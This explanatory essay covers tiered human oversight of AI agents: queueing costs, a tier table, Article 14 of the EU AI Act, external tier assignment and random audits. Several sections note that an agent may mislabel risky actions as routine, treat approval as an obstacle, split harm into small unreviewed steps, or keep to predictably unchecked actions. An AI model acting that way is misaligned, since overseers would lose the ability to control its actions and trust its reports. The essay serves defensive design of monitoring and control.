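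Every extra minute a reviewer spends on one case delays all the cases behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) calls this the congestion cost of reviewer time. It is small when the reviewer has time to spare and large when the queue is long. In the simple model, an extra case adds 10 minutes to the combined wait of the other cases if six cases arrive each hour, and 11 hours if 11 arrive. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats escalation similarly, with a fixed cost for each review and a delay cost that grows with the queue. A payment worth checking on a quiet morning may not be worth checking in a busy hour, so the company should raise its cutoff for review as the queue grows.

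Waiting does the most damage when an alert concerns an action that has already run, because it may become impossible to undo before anyone reviews it. In *SARC*, a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, Besanson (2026) calls human review ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. Those are the right two times to compare, but the average wait is too lenient a test because some cases take much longer. At 8.75 arrivals an hour, about 4% of cases take more than an hour, and at 11 arrivals 37% do. Besanson's remedies include adding reviewers, blocking the action and escalating earlier. Escalating earlier can backfire because, as Besanson also notes, a stricter trigger sends more cases to the queue.

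With 11 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean time from 60 minutes to just over six, a larger drop than most managers would expect. If the company can't afford a second reviewer, it can change the order of the queue. If 2.5 of the 11 cases are public pushes and the reviewer always takes a waiting push next, pushes take about 11 minutes on average and everything else takes about 74.

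Too many cases can also make reviewers' verdicts worse, because reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the system sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observations of real people. The simulation is still a useful warning to companies that measure safety by counting escalations.

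*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tier in advance. If the load goes over that limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Pausing an agent that tidies product descriptions causes little disruption and is much safer than letting the finance manager approve payments in a hurry.

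### Tiers for the kitchen company

A tier is a class of actions that receive the same kind and speed of review. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. This is a sensible start, but the kitchen company can keep trivial irreversible actions out of the last tier by sorting actions by how much unrecoverable loss each could cause.

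| Tier | Actions | Timing | Reviewer | Maximum delay | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits to workspace files | After-the-fact review | An AI monitor; a clerk checks a random sample | One working day | The edit stands |
| 2 | Deletions from the production database that a tested backup covers | After-the-fact review | An AI monitor; alerts go to the database administrator | One hour | Software suspends the agent's right to delete |
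| 3 | Emails to a few customers | Delayed execution | An AI monitor | Ten minutes | The email goes out |
| 4 | Payments to suppliers | Blocking review | The finance manager | One working hour | The request expires, and the agent has to submit it again |
| 5 | Public code pushes, mass mailings, new access rights, and deletions without a tested backup | Blocking review | An AI reviewer, then the person responsible for the system | Four working hours | The software refuses the action |

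In the first two tiers, the maximum delay is the longest time allowed between the action and an effective stop. In the other tiers, it is the longest time the action may wait.

The one-hour deadline for reviewing deletions matters because the longer the records are missing, the more work staff lose when they restore the backup. The €500 estimate would be far too low if the administrator didn't read the alert until the next morning. Suspending the agent's permission to delete limits the damage if the administrator is away.

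Each default in the last column risks the less harmful mistake. An ordinary email sent unchecked usually does little harm, and holding a public push until tomorrow usually delays it by only a day. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer before falling back on a safe default, which would keep some of the company's payments from expiring.

The company also has to find out how reliably its reviewers catch harmful actions. With these figures, a harmful push or payment reaches them only about once every 11 days, so they can approve everything for weeks without making a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the real requests and recording how many the reviewers catch. Planting one each working day would use one of the 70 daily reviews and provide about 20 tests a month, compared with about two from real harmful requests.

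### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The tier table has much in common with Partnership on AI's three factors of stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes correspond roughly to the total loss, and affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more affordances than one with a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory.

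The priority rule has no separate term for affordances, which mostly affect the chance of harm and how far a mistake can spread. For example, if an agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, a fraudulent invoice from a stranger is much less likely to succeed. The company could put every action of a new agent with broad affordances one tier higher until it has a record of how the agent behaves.

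Partnership on AI's factors describe a whole agent, while the table sorts single actions. The factors are therefore more useful before deployment, when the company has no figures for how often each action goes wrong. They also cover problems the table could miss, such as an agent's memory carrying a mistake from one session into the next. But they leave out the number of actions and the time each review takes. Public pushes and payments could both count as high-stakes and irreversible, and the framework would not help the finance manager decide which to check first.

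### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) will require human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product rules. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

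Most of the kitchen company's agents would probably fall outside the duty. According to Nannini and colleagues, agents that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness are high-risk, while those that handle coding, customer service or invoices normally are not. If the company started offering instalment plans and let an agent decide who qualified, it would have to look closely at Article 14.

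Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for tiers instead of human approval of every action. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

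This flexibility fits Anthropic's advice to policymakers. Its study found that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the queue calculations also support it.

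Besanson shows how a company might turn Article 14 into a software rule. In the example, any purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software denies it if nobody decides in time. The company chooses both numbers because the law doesn't specify them. If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and receives six, each case would take 10 minutes on average, including time in the queue, which is exactly the time allowed. In the simple queueing model, as many as 37% of the orders could then expire without a decision. It would be hard to call the oversight effective if so many orders were denied only because time ran out.

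Article 14 aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but the kitchen company has so far counted only its own losses in the priority rule. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company may lose almost nothing, but the applicant loses a chance at a job. The company should include harm to other people in U. Where it can't put a sensible price on that harm, it should place the action in a blocking tier regardless of the score.

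### Who assigns the tier

The agent usually has the most information about what it is trying to do, but if a developer lets it label its own actions, it could label a risky one as routine. It could do this without being malicious, because training rewards it for finishing the task. Trębacz and colleagues give this as the reason for putting Auto-review in a separate agent, since the main agent may treat getting approval as another obstacle to finishing the task.

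The company can meet this objection by having software outside the agent assign the tier. AWS recommends enforcing tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, where the agent can't skip the check. Younesi takes risk labels from outside the model and treats a tool's self-description as an untrusted hint, because the tool's developer may have described it wrongly. Hurried users can also weaken tiers. OpenAI (2026) lets its administrators set limits on Codex that users cannot override.

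The agent's own uncertainty is still useful for assigning tiers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A company can let an agent move an action to a higher tier but never to a lower one. It should also count how often the agent does this, because an agent that moved every action up would fill the review queue.

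### When the same command changes tier

Younesi assigns tiers to the whole call, including its inputs, because a command's name is a poor guide to both its tier and its reversibility. For example, a deletion limited by a narrow filter and a deletion of everything can use the same tool but belong in different tiers. Similarly, OpenAI's rules for Codex allow one server-management program to run commands that only inspect the servers without approval, but do not extend that permission to the program's other commands.

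Sometimes even the full command is not enough to determine an action's tier. Deleting the customer records, for example, belongs in the second tier only while a working backup exists. The program in *POLAR* marks some actions as reversible only under a stated condition, which it checks against the current state of the database. The kitchen company's software could similarly check whether last night's backup finished.

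People will still disagree about which tier some actions belong in, as they do about reversibility. Turan had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious persona called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan had chosen hard cases, and real people might agree more or less than the personas did.

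If the software can't determine which tier an action belongs in, the company can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Treating a public push as a file edit gives up a review worth €32.40, while treating a file edit as a public push uses a review that would have saved €3.60 on a payment. An unclear action should therefore go to the reviewer if its chance of publishing something is above about one in nine. Sending every unclear action to the reviewer would be simpler, but if even 1% of the 9,000 daily file edits were unclear, that would add 90 cases a day.

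### Harm in small steps

A scheme that scores each action separately also misses harm that builds up over many low-tier steps, like gradual deletions by an agent whose goal has drifted. Someone could split a harmful job into such steps to avoid review.

The company can respond by also using running totals to set an action's tier. Software can add up what the agents have paid, deleted or sent over a day and over longer periods, and move the next action to a higher tier when a total passes a limit. The totals should cover all the company's agents, because separate totals would miss harm that several agents cause together. Besanson describes related work by Kaptein and colleagues, who judge each proposed action together with the steps that led to it and the state of the organisation.

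*POLAR* gives a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step. This catches a single irreversible action hidden among harmless ones, but on its own it would miss a loss that builds up from steps that each look repairable. Triggering a review when a running total gets too high can catch that kind of loss, but only if the company knows what to count. It will also interrupt legitimate work on busy days, such as when the company pays all its suppliers at the end of the month. Reviewing actions afterward, across many sessions, is still necessary to catch combinations that nobody thought to add up.

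### Random review in every tier

Fixed tiers make it predictable which actions nobody will examine closely. A person or an agent that wanted to avoid notice could keep to those actions. Unintentional mistakes can also build up among them, because the company put them in a low tier based on estimates that nobody has checked since. Srikumar makes a related argument for monitoring in general in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, saying that constraints on an agent work only against failures that someone predicted, so a company needs monitoring for the others.

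The usual answer is to review some actions at random in every tier, so that no action is certain to escape review. If the kitchen company moves five of its 70 reviews from payments to these random checks, it gives up €18 a day, or about 2% of the €828. The clerk can examine low-tier actions after they have run, so these checks do not hold up the agents. Software outside the agent should choose the actions to review, and nobody should be able to predict its choices.

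Five extra checks on file edits directly save less than a cent. Their main value is in testing whether actions are in the right tier. Suppose 1% of the actions the software labels as file edits change something outside the workspace, perhaps because a folder publishes automatically to the company's website. At five checks a day, the clerk would find the first one after about 20 days on average. Without random review, the company might not learn of the problem until a customer noticed it. The company can also use the sample to estimate how often low-tier actions go wrong, which it cannot do if reviewers see only payments and pushes.

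Random review by a person is a weak defence against rare, deliberate harm, because five checks among 9,000 edits will almost always miss a single bad one. The AI monitor that reads every session is more likely to catch it, though the monitor may have blind spots that random human checks would eventually reveal. When the clerk finds an action in the wrong tier, the company should correct it and also move every action of the same kind to a higher tier until someone has worked out why the software misjudged it.
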